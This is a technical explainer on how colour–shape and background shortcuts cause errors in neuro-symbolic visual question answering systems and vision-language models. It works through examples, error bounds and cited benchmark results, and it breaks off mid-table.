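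- **Vary the number of labels.** A single result with 30,000 questions would not have shown that FiLM made most of its gain with the first 10,000.

A developer could take a recogniser trained in condition A and fine-tune separate copies on 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 images from condition B, mixing images from A into each set and repeating every run with several random seeds. Fine-tuning a recogniser that lacks the shortcut on the same images would show how much of any loss in performance is due to overfitting.

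## How recognition errors change a reasoning system's answers

Mislabelling a shape changes only some of a system's answers, so its accuracy on questions can hide errors in recognising shapes, as TbD's did after fine-tuning.

### One scene and a fixed program

Suppose a scene from condition B contains a brown rubber cylinder, a cyan metal cube and a red rubber sphere. A recogniser that learned in condition A to identify spheres by their roundness and other shapes by their colour labels the cylinder a cube and the cube a cylinder. It identifies the sphere and every colour and material correctly.

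A reasoner with fixed rules then runs a short program for each question. In *A Neuro-Symbolic ASP Pipeline for Visual Question Answering*, Eiter, Higuera and colleagues (2022) wrote the steps of CLEVR's programs as logical rules. "Filter" keeps the objects with a given attribute, "unique" requires exactly one object, and "query" reads one of that object's attributes.

| Question | Program | Correct answer | System's answer |
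|---|---|---|---|
| How many cubes are there? | Filter cubes, count | 1 | 1 |
| What colour is the cube? | Filter cubes, unique, query colour | Cyan | Brown |
| What material is the cyan thing? | Filter cyan, unique, query material | Metal | Metal |
| What material is the cyan cube? | Filter cyan, filter cubes, unique, query material | Metal | None |
| Are the brown thing and the cyan thing the same shape? | Query both shapes, compare | No | No |

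The count is right by luck, because the program counted the wrong object. The answer "brown" is wrong even though the colour label it came from is correct. Shape errors cannot affect the answer to the question about the cyan thing, because the program for that question never uses shape.

The program finds no match for the cyan cube. Eiter and colleagues' rules then give no answer. Yi and colleagues' NS-VQA executor picks a possible answer at random when a step raises an error. If it treats an empty result as an error, it will be right half the time here, since there are only two materials.

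So the system gets three of the five answers right even though two of its three shape labels are wrong. How often wrong labels still lead to right answers depends on the scene and the question. A recogniser that labels every cube a cylinder and every cylinder a cube reports the number of cylinders as the number of cubes, so its count is right only when the two numbers are equal. If each object is equally likely to be any of the three shapes, the numbers are equal in 26% of scenes with three objects and 15% of scenes with ten. But a complete swap never changes whether two objects have the same shape, so this recogniser would get a perfect score on a test made up only of such comparisons.

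### How label errors limit answer errors

If the program is correct and the recogniser finds every object, then

P(wrong answer) ≤ P(label 1 is wrong) + P(label 2 is wrong) + …

where the sum covers the labels that the program would read in a correct table. If all of these are right, the program takes the same steps as it would with the correct table and gets the same answer. A wrong answer therefore requires at least one wrong label, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

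To answer "What colour is the cube?" in the scene above, the system reads three shape labels and one colour label. If each of these four labels is wrong 2% of the time, the answer is wrong at most 8% of the time.

Errors from a shortcut are related, because the same unusual colours cause all of them. Multiplying the four labels' accuracies treats the errors as independent. On that assumption, all four labels would be right with probability 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, so at most 7.8% of answers would be wrong. For rare, independent errors, this nearly agrees with the earlier calculation.

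Suppose every scene has one cube, one cylinder and one sphere. Nine scenes in ten use condition A's colours and the tenth uses condition B's. The recogniser follows the colour rule and makes no other mistakes, so each cube or cylinder label is wrong 10% of the time. The table gives the chance of a wrong answer, ignoring lucky guesses:

| Question | Upper bound | If errors were independent | Actual |
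|---|---|---|---|
| How many cubes are there? | 20% | 18% | 0% |
| What colour is the cube? | 20% | 19% | 10% |

The two labels always flip together, so their errors cancel and the count stays correct. If the errors were independent, the count would be wrong whenever exactly one label flipped, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The colour question needs both labels to be right, which happens in 90% of scenes, compared with 81% if the errors were independent.

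Assuming that errors are independent is too pessimistic here, but it can be too optimistic in other cases. Suppose a developer adds a second recogniser and accepts a label only when the two agree. If each recogniser independently mislabels 10% of cubes and cylinders, both will mislabel the same object 1% of the time. If both learned the same colour rule, they will mislabel the same 10% of objects, and comparing their labels will reveal none of these errors.

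### Passing on probabilities instead of one label

A recogniser usually computes a probability for each possible label. NS-VQA passes only the most likely label to the reasoner, so a near-tie looks the same as a certainty. For their *Super-CLEVR* experiments, Li and colleagues built a probabilistic version, P-NSVQA. It gives every object an initial selection probability of 1, then at each filter multiplies this by the recogniser's probability that the object has the attribute being filtered for.

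Take the question "What material is the brown cylinder?" and two recognisers that both prefer the wrong shapes, one of them barely and the other strongly. The numbers are invented:

| | Brown cylinder | Cyan cube |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "brown" | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Probability of "cylinder", unsure recogniser | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Selection probability, unsure recogniser | 0.44 | 0.006 |
| Probability of "cylinder", confident recogniser | 0.001 | 0.999 |
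| Selection probability, confident recogniser | 0.001 | 0.010 |

With hard labels, neither recogniser would report a brown cylinder. With probabilities, the program picks the right object when it uses the unsure recogniser, because the word "brown" is enough to identify it. With the confident recogniser, the program picks the cyan cube and answers "metal" instead of "rubber".

Expressing uncertainty does not always prevent a wrong answer. If the recogniser gives the brown cylinder a 0.55 chance of being a cube and the cyan cube 0.45, the answer to "What colour is the cube?" is still "brown", because nothing else in the question favours the cyan object. P-NSVQA also uses a threshold of 0.7 when counting, so it would count no cubes, whereas hard labels gave the right count by luck.

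Li and colleagues trained both versions on vehicles with random colours, then tested them on three sets of images:

| Tested on | Hard labels | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random colours | 92.8% | 95.8% |
| Colours that differ within categories | 78.7% | 87.1% |
| Colours that differ between categories | 77.9% | 87.2% |

Using probabilities removed about 40% of the errors in every row, including the row where nothing had changed since training, so it looks more like a general improvement than a specific defence against new colour–shape pairs. The lower two rows are also weak evidence about colour shortcuts, because the losses there probably came from surface texture.

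Li and colleagues ran a closer test of a learned bias, using uneven training data in which each successive shape, colour and material was half as common as the one before. When they reversed these frequencies, using probabilities reduced the error rate from 28.7% to 20.3%, a 29% reduction, compared with 36% when the frequencies stayed the same. On GQA's real photographs, the two versions scored almost the same, at 39.6% and 39.7%.

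Eiter and colleagues instead used a detector that scores 96 classes, one for each kind of CLEVR object. The system keeps every class whose score is high enough, and a logic solver searches for the most plausible combination that yields an answer. If a question asks for the shape of the red object and the detector scores "blue" highest, the solver can still use "red", because the question implies that a red object exists.

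With a poorly trained detector, giving the reasoning system alternative labels instead of only hard labels raised accuracy from 64.4% to 84.1%. Most of the gain came from questions that had previously received no answer, as the share of unanswered questions fell from 18.0% to 2.4%. With the best-trained detector, accuracy was 97.0% with hard labels and 96.9% with alternatives. NeurASP, an earlier system that considers all 96 classes, reached 86.1% with the poorly trained detector but took about 59 times as long.

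This method would probably not help a detector trained in condition A, because 32 of the 96 classes would have no training examples. Those classes would score close to zero, so "cyan cube" would rarely be among the alternatives.

Probabilities can't correct an error about which the recogniser is certain, and perfect correlations encourage certainty, as in the worked example of gradient starvation.

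Separate probabilities for each object also don't show that the errors occur together. In the example where one scene in ten has swapped colours, a recogniser might correctly give each shape label a 90% chance of being right. A program that multiplies these numbers gives "exactly one cube" a probability of 82%, although the scene certainly contains exactly one. Avoiding this error requires probabilities for whole scenes, which are much harder to compute.

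### A learned reasoner can fail with perfect labels

Unlike fixed rules, a neural network that replaces them can learn that brown things are usually cubes. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested learned reasoners on rendered scenes from CLEVRTex (textured shapes), Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C (household objects).

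In these experiments, 20% of the possible attribute combinations were reserved for testing, and the training sets varied in how many of the rest they included. For CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, the training sets ranged from 80% of all combinations (the easiest) to 20% (the hardest). For Super-CLEVR, the range was 10% to 1%, because larger shares made the test too easy. Every training set had 40,000 images, regardless of how many combinations it included.

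The reasoner was a small transformer that received the question and a description of the image. For most runs, the description came from DINOv2 or SigLIP2, two pretrained image networks whose weights Kapl and colleagues did not change. They also made "object-centric" versions of these descriptions, compressed into seven vectors, ideally one for each object and one for the background. As a control, they trained a reasoner on the true attributes of every object.

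The table gives the accuracy of the larger, five-layer reasoner on unseen combinations after the least varied training:

| Input besides the question | CLEVRTex | *Super-CLEVR* | MOVi-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4% | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| DINOv2 | 55.4% | 51.7% | 54.0% |
| Object-centric DINOv2 | 55.5% | 52.1% | 54.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 58.4% | 54.3% | 54.6% |
| Object-centric SigLIP2 | 59.3% | 53.5% | 55.3% |
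| True attributes | 76.2% | 67.0% | 78.8% |

The reasoner given true attributes scored between 97% and 100% on familiar combinations and 20 to 30 percentage points lower on unseen ones, even though its input contained no recognition errors. The reasoner that used DINOv2 lost 30 to 38 points, so a large part of its drop could also have come from reasoning rather than recognition errors. A correct fixed program would have answered every question correctly from the true attributes.

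Training on more varied combinations improved the scores. With the most combinations, the reasoner given true attributes scored 99.2%, 93.3% and 96.3% on the same tests. Making the reasoner larger did not reliably improve results with DINOv2. With a two-layer reasoner, the object-centric version of DINOv2 beat the original in eight of nine comparisons, by up to 12.3 points. With five layers and the hardest training condition, no object-centric version differed from its original by more than a point.

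A reasoner can fail like this by learning the correlation itself. Suppose a network trains on correct tables from condition A. Every brown object that isn't a sphere is a cube, so the network can ignore whether the table says "cube" or "cylinder" when asked about its shape. A network that does this will call a brown cylinder a cube in condition B, even if the table says "cylinder". Kapl and colleagues' results do not show how often this happened, because a reasoner could also have failed by storing whole combinations as single patterns.

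### Right answers from wrong labels

NS-VQA's recogniser learned from correct labels for every object. Many neuro-symbolic systems, which join a neural network to logical rules, have no such labels and learn only from whether the final answer is right. This creates another problem, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls a *reasoning shortcut*. The system fits the training answers as well as possible, but the concepts it passes to the rules do not have their intended meaning.

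The main example is a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. If its recogniser reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops at the right times. But when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation mentions a red light that isn't there. If an ambulance uses the same recogniser and is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, it will not stop for pedestrians during one.

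The number of possible reasoning shortcuts depends on the rules. Let *g* be the true concepts in an image, β(*g*) the answer the rules give for them, and α a way of relabelling concepts. The relabelling fits the training data if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of relabellings that pass this test, minus one for the correct labelling. This count covers relabellings that always give the same true concept the same label.

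Suppose a network labels one object at a time as cube, cylinder or sphere, and is trained only on questions about whether two objects have the same shape. There are 3³ = 27 ways to assign the three labels to the three shapes. Six give different shapes different labels, and each of these six yields the correct answer to every question. One is the intended labelling, and the other five, such as the one that swaps cube and cylinder, are reasoning shortcuts. More images of the same kind cannot rule out any of these shortcuts.

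Adding the question "Is this a sphere?" rules out every labelling except the intended one and the swap. One labelled cube is then enough to identify the intended one. Extra tasks generally help if they depend on distinctions that the first task does not.

Marconato and colleagues' experiments show how much the scores for answers and concepts can differ. The researchers measure both with F1, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 100. The arithmetic results below are for the Semantic Loss, a method that penalises a network when its concepts and answers break the rules. The driving results are for DeepProbLog, which computes answers from concepts using probabilistic logic.

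| Task and training | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits, 16 of 100 pairs | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Add two digits, a few pairs | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| Multiply the same pairs | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Add and multiply them | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Choose driving actions | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Choose driving actions, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

In the first row, every training pair had either two even digits or two odd digits, so the network could swap the meanings of even and odd digits without changing any of the sums. Learning addition and multiplication together made this kind of confusion much harder. In the driving task, concept labels improved concept recognition but slightly reduced the answer score.

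Reasoning shortcuts can also occur when the training data include every combination. In one such test on adding digits, 83% to 100% of the well-trained models had a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the researchers made each concept depend only on its own digit. But all the arithmetic models in the table also had this restriction, so it was not enough to prevent shortcuts when many combinations were missing.

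The inequality between label errors and answer errors therefore means that accurate labels guarantee accurate answers, but the reverse is not true. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review a theorem on this in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. If an answer can follow from more than one set of concepts and the network is flexible enough, the loss on answers can be zero while the loss on concepts is arbitrarily large.

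Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an algorithm that checks before training whether the rules allow only the intended labelling, and another that adds constraints until they do. The rules can meet this requirement only if swapping two concept values never turns one valid labelling into another. The same-shape question fails this condition. Takemura et al. also prove that the check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

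Other work changes how the network learns. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes prototype-based networks and shows that they allow far fewer shortcuts if images of the same concept form clusters in the network's features. It also notes that earlier remedies without concept labels failed on harder tests. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) separates networks that satisfy the rules trivially from those that satisfy them with an unintended meaning. The second group includes networks that swap cubes and cylinders.

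Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they have to cover the right combinations. Condition A has no labels for eight colour–shape pairs. A flexible network could assign any of three shapes to each missing pair, so 3⁸ = 6,561 labellings fit the training data perfectly. These include the correct labelling and the one that follows the colour rule. The labels in condition A force the network to identify the shape correctly for the pairs they cover, which training on answers alone might not do.

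### Finding out which component failed

A colour shortcut in the recogniser, a correlation learned by the reasoner and a reasoning shortcut can all cause wrong answers in a new setting. To tell them apart, a developer can compare the recogniser's labels with the true ones in both conditions, then give the reasoner the true labels without retraining it. The table shows the expected results when only one fault is present and, in the last row, the reasoner uses fixed rules:

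| Fault | Labels in A | Labels in B | Answers in B from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shortcut in the recogniser | Right | Often wrong | Right |
| Correlation learned by the reasoner | Right | Right | Often wrong |
| Reasoning shortcut | Often wrong | Often wrong | Right |

The comparison in condition A is essential because replacing the labels in B gives the same result for a colour shortcut and a reasoning shortcut. The comparison should list which shapes the recogniser confuses. Marconato and colleagues' overview describes a simpler measure, concept collapse, which detects when a network merges several concepts into one, but it would miss a network that consistently labels cubes as cylinders and cylinders as cubes.

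If true labels are scarce, the overview suggests training several systems and checking whether their concepts agree. Disagreement is a sign of reasoning shortcuts, since different runs may settle on different labellings. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are no shortcuts, and would be especially weak in condition A, where most networks are likely to learn the same colour rule.

Two faults can also occur together. Suppose a system with a learned reasoner answers 60% of questions correctly in B, and 80% when true labels replace the recogniser's. The recogniser caused some of the errors, but those on the remaining 20% of questions must come from the reasoner or the program. Running a correct fixed program on the recogniser's labels then shows how many errors those labels cause by themselves.

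Replacing the predicted labels with true ones is harder to interpret if the recogniser and reasoner were trained together from answers alone. They may have learned to use "cube" for cylinders, in which case true labels would make the answers worse even in condition A. If the reasoner takes features instead of labels, there is no table to replace. Kapl and colleagues trained a new reasoner on the true attributes, which shows what such a reasoner tends to learn but not what went wrong in an existing one.

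## Studies of pretrained vision and vision-language models

Many systems that answer questions about photographs still divide the work between a recogniser and a reasoner. The recogniser is an *image encoder*, a network already trained on a huge collection of images, and the reasoner is a large language model. Together they form one kind of *vision-language model*, which is any model that relates images to text. CLIP is a simpler kind that only scores how well a text matches an image.

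The encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the popular method of connecting a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model this way and then training the combined model, usually on questions about images.

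The language model receives the image vectors before the question. Each position in the input can usually draw only on earlier ones, so the image vectors contain nothing about the question, as Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused*. NS-VQA's recogniser likewise finished its table of objects without access to the question.

Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, note that many vision-language models use encoders based on CLIP. A shortcut in CLIP's vectors could therefore affect all of these models.

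Shortcuts are harder to study in pretrained models than in CoGenT because researchers have to guess which correlations a model might have learned. CLEVR's official page lists every colour–shape combination in CoGenT's condition A. But OpenAI has not released the 400 million image–text pairs used to train the original CLIP, and Google's WebLI dataset, with ten billion pairs, is too large to check by hand.

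The recogniser's output is also harder to check, because it has no entry labelled "cube". To find out whether the vectors encode an object's shape, a researcher has to train a *probe*, a small classifier like Hermann and Lampinen's decoder. The probe can miss information that is present, or get the right answer through a shortcut of its own.

### How captions allow shortcuts

Captions rarely mention everything in a photograph, and *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to explain how CLIP learns shortcuts. CLIP's training moves each image's vector towards its caption's vector and away from those of other captions. If most photographs captioned "a photo of a landbird" show land behind the bird, training can align the caption with the land as well as the bird, even though the caption doesn't mention the background.

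To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with the vector for one caption per class and picks the closest match. Ye and colleagues tested five models of this type on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, without training them on that dataset:

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 88.7% | 41.0% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 80.4% | 27.5% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 88.6% | 27.6% |
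| ALIGN | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| AltCLIP | 90.3% | 37.2% |

Four of the five models scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, in their worst group. Misleading backgrounds would explain this, but so would a general preference for one of the two labels. ALIGN had the lowest average accuracy but the highest worst-group accuracy, so choosing a model by its average would have been a mistake if the backgrounds were going to change.

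### Model size and training data in 194 models

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models from 16 families. All match images with text, as CLIP does, and none includes a language model that writes answers. The models range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and cover 24 training datasets.

The researchers gave every model three tasks, again without further training:

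- **ImageNet** measures general recognition.
- **CelebA** asks whether a celebrity's hair is blonde. Gender is the misleading cue, and blonde men are usually the hardest group.
- **UrbanCars** asks whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Its makers pasted each car onto a city or country background and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, so there are two misleading cues.

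The study scored models on CelebA and UrbanCars by worst-group accuracy. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each model property and performance. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Property | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
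| Number of patches per image | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at general recognition, but size hardly predicted performance when there were two misleading cues. Sarridis and colleagues call this *bias complexity sensitivity*. The figures depend on caption wording. With 80 other templates, the correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy was 0.19 instead of 0.05, and the correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was 0.49.

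Larger models are often trained on more data too, so the researchers also compared models within sets that differed only in size. The 11 sets gave 26 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, with an average gain of 2.6 points across all 26. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

That average loss comes entirely from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The nine comparisons within those families average a loss of 14.9 points, while the other 17 average a gain of 1.5 points. Scores also vary erratically with size. Four CLIP models trained on the LAION-2B dataset scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, from smallest to largest. The evidence shows that a larger model is not reliably safer, but it does not establish that size does harm.

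More training data was a better predictor of performance, and Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection. Models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this 25-point gap to curation alone, but the two averages cover different network designs.

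Their results for another pair of datasets are less favourable to curation. CommonPool-1B is unfiltered web data, and DataComp-1B is a filtered selection from the same pool. Models trained on the filtered version averaged 28 points higher on CelebA, but both groups averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. These averages also combine different network designs. Curation seems to help with some cues but not others, presumably depending on what the filter removes.

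### Finding cues nobody has listed

CelebA and UrbanCars test cues that their makers chose in advance. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for others. For each target object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 suggests things that often appear near it, such as a road. An object detector then ranks photographs by how clearly they show each suggested cue. The researchers ask the model under test whether it sees a hydrant in the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked images, and keep the cue that changes its answers most.

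They ran this search on photographs with and without the target object. The table shows how often each model classified the object as present, averaged over the object categories of COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

| Model | Object and cue | Object, no cue | Cue, no object | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
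| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

These results are for the strongest of up to 32 suggested cues per object, so they overstate the effect of a typical cue. Hosseini and colleagues checked that the gaps were larger than a random ranking would produce. Warning a model about the cue did not help, and on one dataset it widened Qwen2-VL's gap from 6.2 to 8.1 points.

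However, photographs with and without a cue can differ in other ways. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as warehouses. Hydrant size alone would produce exactly these scores if the model recognised 98% of large hydrants and 78% of small ones in any setting, and if 90% of the hydrants in the street photographs were large but only 25% of the others were. Ruling this out requires changing the background behind the same hydrant.

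*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looks for associations in image search, where there may be no correct answer to score against. It uses a second model to caption every image in a collection, then compares how often each described feature appears in the top search results and in the whole collection. In a search of a set of faces for "good", for example, one model returned a disproportionate number of smiling people.

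Imperfect captions can still show the direction of an excess. If the captioning model mentions a smile for 80% of smiling faces and 10% of other faces, a true excess of 20 percentage points will appear as (0.8 − 0.1) × 20 = 14 points. This assumes that the model's error rates are the same in the search results as in the whole collection. If both models share a shortcut, the captioning model may make more mistakes on the images that the search model ranks highest.

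### Familiar objects with one detail changed

A model can also answer from what it learned about an object in training instead of what the picture shows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by altering pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a chicken or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five models from that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes.

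All five models scored 100% on the unaltered pictures, but this does not show that they can count, because a model that recognises a chicken can recall how many legs chickens have. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17% across seven subjects. They correctly counted the legs of 1.0% of the altered birds and 2.5% of the altered mammals. About 76% of all answers for these pictures, or about nine in ten of the wrong ones, were the familiar number. Such consistent errors are stronger evidence of a shortcut than low accuracy alone.

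Removing the background of the altered images raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that the surroundings helped trigger the familiar answer. Adding the subject's name to the image lowered accuracy by two to six points. The models also made such errors on patterned grids, where outside knowledge could not have caused them. When one cell broke the pattern, the models often described it as if it matched its neighbours.

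*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports a similar result with visual illusions. Many models kept the same answer when the researchers altered a well-known illusion so that the right answer changed.

Newer models still have trouble with perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities. Before its developers added results for GPT-6 Astra, on 16% of its 2,876 questions, all eight models had answered wrongly in all three attempts. That share was 62% for counting and 25% for recognising contours. GPT-6 Astra then came first in 11 abilities but scored below Qwen 3.8 Max on colour perception. The scores measure how well a model perceives colours and contours, but not whether it guesses one from the other.

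*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Errors in visual perception accounted for 53%, errors in inferring things the image does not directly show for 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning for 5%. When at least five models failed on the same task, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. A second model asked to check the first may therefore miss many of its errors, as a second recogniser would if both had learned condition A's colour rule.

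Longer reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy. In Vo and colleagues' tests, accuracy on some questions rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* examined models that write phrases such as "let me check the figure again" while they reason. After a model had produced its reasoning, the researchers replaced the image with a similar one that had a different meaning. The models overwhelmingly failed to detect the change, and accuracy fell by up to 60%.

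### Encoder or language model?

When a vision-language model describes an object wrongly, the encoder may still have represented the object correctly, and the language model may not have used that information.

Hosseini and colleagues found evidence that the encoder contributes to the shortcut. They trained simple classifiers on the encoder's vectors, without any language model, to recognise objects that usually appear with a strong cue. Accuracy was about six points higher on average when the cue was present, close to the gap for the whole Qwen2-VL model. The classifiers could have learned the shortcut from their own training photographs, but this is less likely because the gap persisted when the researchers changed the mix of training images. Even so, Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer experiments showed that a gap in a classifier's accuracy does not prove that the vectors lack information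 about the object.

Fu and colleagues found that whole systems did much worse than their own encoders. In one task, a dot marks a point in one image, four lettered dots mark points in another, and the system has to find the match. To test the encoder alone, they compared its vectors at the marked points and chose the most similar. They also gave the whole system a blank image to see how it would answer without seeing anything. These are the results for an encoder called DINOv2:

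| Task | Encoder alone | Whole system | Whole system, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match points between views of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match corresponding parts of objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match styles of art | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

The useful information remained in the projector and most layers of the language model. Adjusting the prompt helped little. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned the encoder, projector and language model separately on 5,000 examples, changing the same number of weights each time. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks.

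However, the comparison favours the encoder, because the researchers gave it the dots' locations, while the whole system had to find the dots and match them to their letters. After fine-tuning, the language model attended more to the dots and letters, so locating them was probably part of the difficulty. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) also found that visual information persists well into the language model. On tasks that involve outlining objects, this information increased over the first two thirds of the layers, then dropped steeply.

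### Colour and shape that a model encodes but does not use

Veikherman and colleagues studied questions about the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, which are closer to the questions in CLEVR. They wanted to know how often a model gives a wrong answer even though it has encoded the right one.

Their probe converts each image vector into a ranking of words, using the same step that the language model uses to choose its next word. If "yellow" ranks above "red" and "blue" in the rankings for a yellow car, this counts as evidence that the model has encoded the colour. The probe combines the rankings from every layer. A second probe checks whether the vectors represent the car at all.

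The probes found the necessary evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Because the probes make mistakes, the researchers also calculated a minimum. In LLaVA's case, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The researchers added noise to the objects to estimate how often the probes correctly report that evidence is missing, and the published minimum implies a rate of about 69%. If *q* is the share of errors in which the evidence really is missing, then

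0.69 × *q* ≤ 0.156,

so *q* is at most about 22.5%. The model must therefore have encoded the answer in at least 77.5% of its errors. The same calculation gives 61.0% for Qwen.

The calculation assumes that noise makes the probes behave much as they would if the evidence were missing. That may not hold if a probe uses a shortcut. The vectors for a lemon might rank "yellow" highly because they represent a lemon, even if they contain nothing about that particular lemon's colour. Images with randomly assigned colours, as in ordinary CLEVR, would be a better test.

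The researchers also increased the language model's attention to the object. This corrected 25% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although three quarters of the supposedly correctable errors remained. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, likewise raised accuracy in several model families without training by highlighting the parts of the image that the models' deeper layers already attended to.

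### When the text suggests another answer

One reason a language model might ignore what the encoder supplies is that the text already suggests an answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, gave models sentences with a missing word, each paired with an image that supplied it. In one example, the sentence is "Some women are playing __ on the beach," and the image shows women playing soccer while men play volleyball. From the text alone, a model may predict "volleyball".

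They divided the task into four stages and tested each with simple questions:

1. Is soccer being played in the image?
2. Are the women playing soccer, and the men volleyball?
3. Are the women playing volleyball, or the men soccer?
4. Which word completes the sentence?

They then took cases where the model had chosen a wrong word from the text alone, and compared those where it kept that word after receiving the image ("biased" cases) with those where it corrected its choice. Across four models, accuracy in the biased cases was about 10 points lower at each of the first two stages and 34 points lower at the third. Gemma 3 4B answered the third-stage questions correctly in only 16% of biased cases.

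Fang and colleagues conclude that rejecting misleading alternatives is a critical stage. But the correct answer is "yes" at the first two stages and "no" at the third, so a tendency to answer "yes" could produce part of this pattern. A model that has just completed the sentence with "volleyball" can also be expected to agree that the women are playing it.

Their more direct test looked only at cases in which a model had answered all the questions in the first three stages correctly. In those cases, its final word was right at least 89.9% of the time, even when the text strongly favoured the wrong word. Accuracy was 1.8 to 7.8 points higher when the text favoured the wrong word less strongly. Text can therefore override what a model has correctly perceived, but it did so fairly rarely in these tests.

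In some cases a small change of wording, such as replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", changed the answer. Fang and colleagues selected these examples to show that the effect exists, not how common it is, and they note that the new wording might have affected the answer in other ways. They also found that larger models more often used the image to overrule the text.

### Faults in the connection between the two

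A vision-language model can also fail to recognise a concept that its image encoder and language model have both learned. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reports that this happens when the concept is missing from the paired images and text used to connect the two parts. Something similar could happen with colour–shape pairs. If the paired data contained no brown cylinders, the model might describe one wrongly even though its encoder can recognise it.

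The language model can also make up for a weak encoder. Takishita and colleagues blocked some of the information exchange between image patches in three CLIP-based systems, which left the image vectors with less context. The language model largely recovered the lost performance. A system that answers correctly may therefore have poor image vectors, just as a count can be correct even when the shape labels are wrong.

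*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tried to correct the bias without changing the encoder, by training the projector and a small set of additional weights in the language model. One version of the training reinforced correct answers on images that showed only the object and discouraged the model from reporting the object when only its background was visible. This reduced errors from misleading backgrounds in most of the paper's tests. The frozen encoder must have supplied enough information for the better answers, but its vectors may still have carried the bias.

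The evidence that the encoder causes errors is compatible with the evidence that the language model does. For simple questions about colour and shape, the best estimates suggest that most errors occur after the information has been encoded, but these estimates come from two models with about seven billion parameters each. The proportions may differ in larger systems, or for medical images, which Sarridis and colleagues leave to future work.

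### What audits cannot prove about cause

An audit of a finished model can show that its answers change with a cue. Editing only that cue, as UrbanCars does by pasting the same kinds of car onto different backgrounds, gives good evidence that the cue causes the change. It does not explain why the model learned to use the cue, which might have been highly predictive in the training data, or only weakly predictive but highly available. Separating these explanations requires training otherwise identical models with and without the correlation. Researchers can do this with little compute using CoGenT, but repeating it with billions of web images would take far more compute.

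A developer can still test a current model for a colour–shape shortcut without knowing its training data. Suppose one rendered scene contains a red cube and a blue cylinder, and a second is identical except that the two colours have changed places. The developer asks "What shape is the red object?" about both:

| How the model answers | First scene | Second scene |
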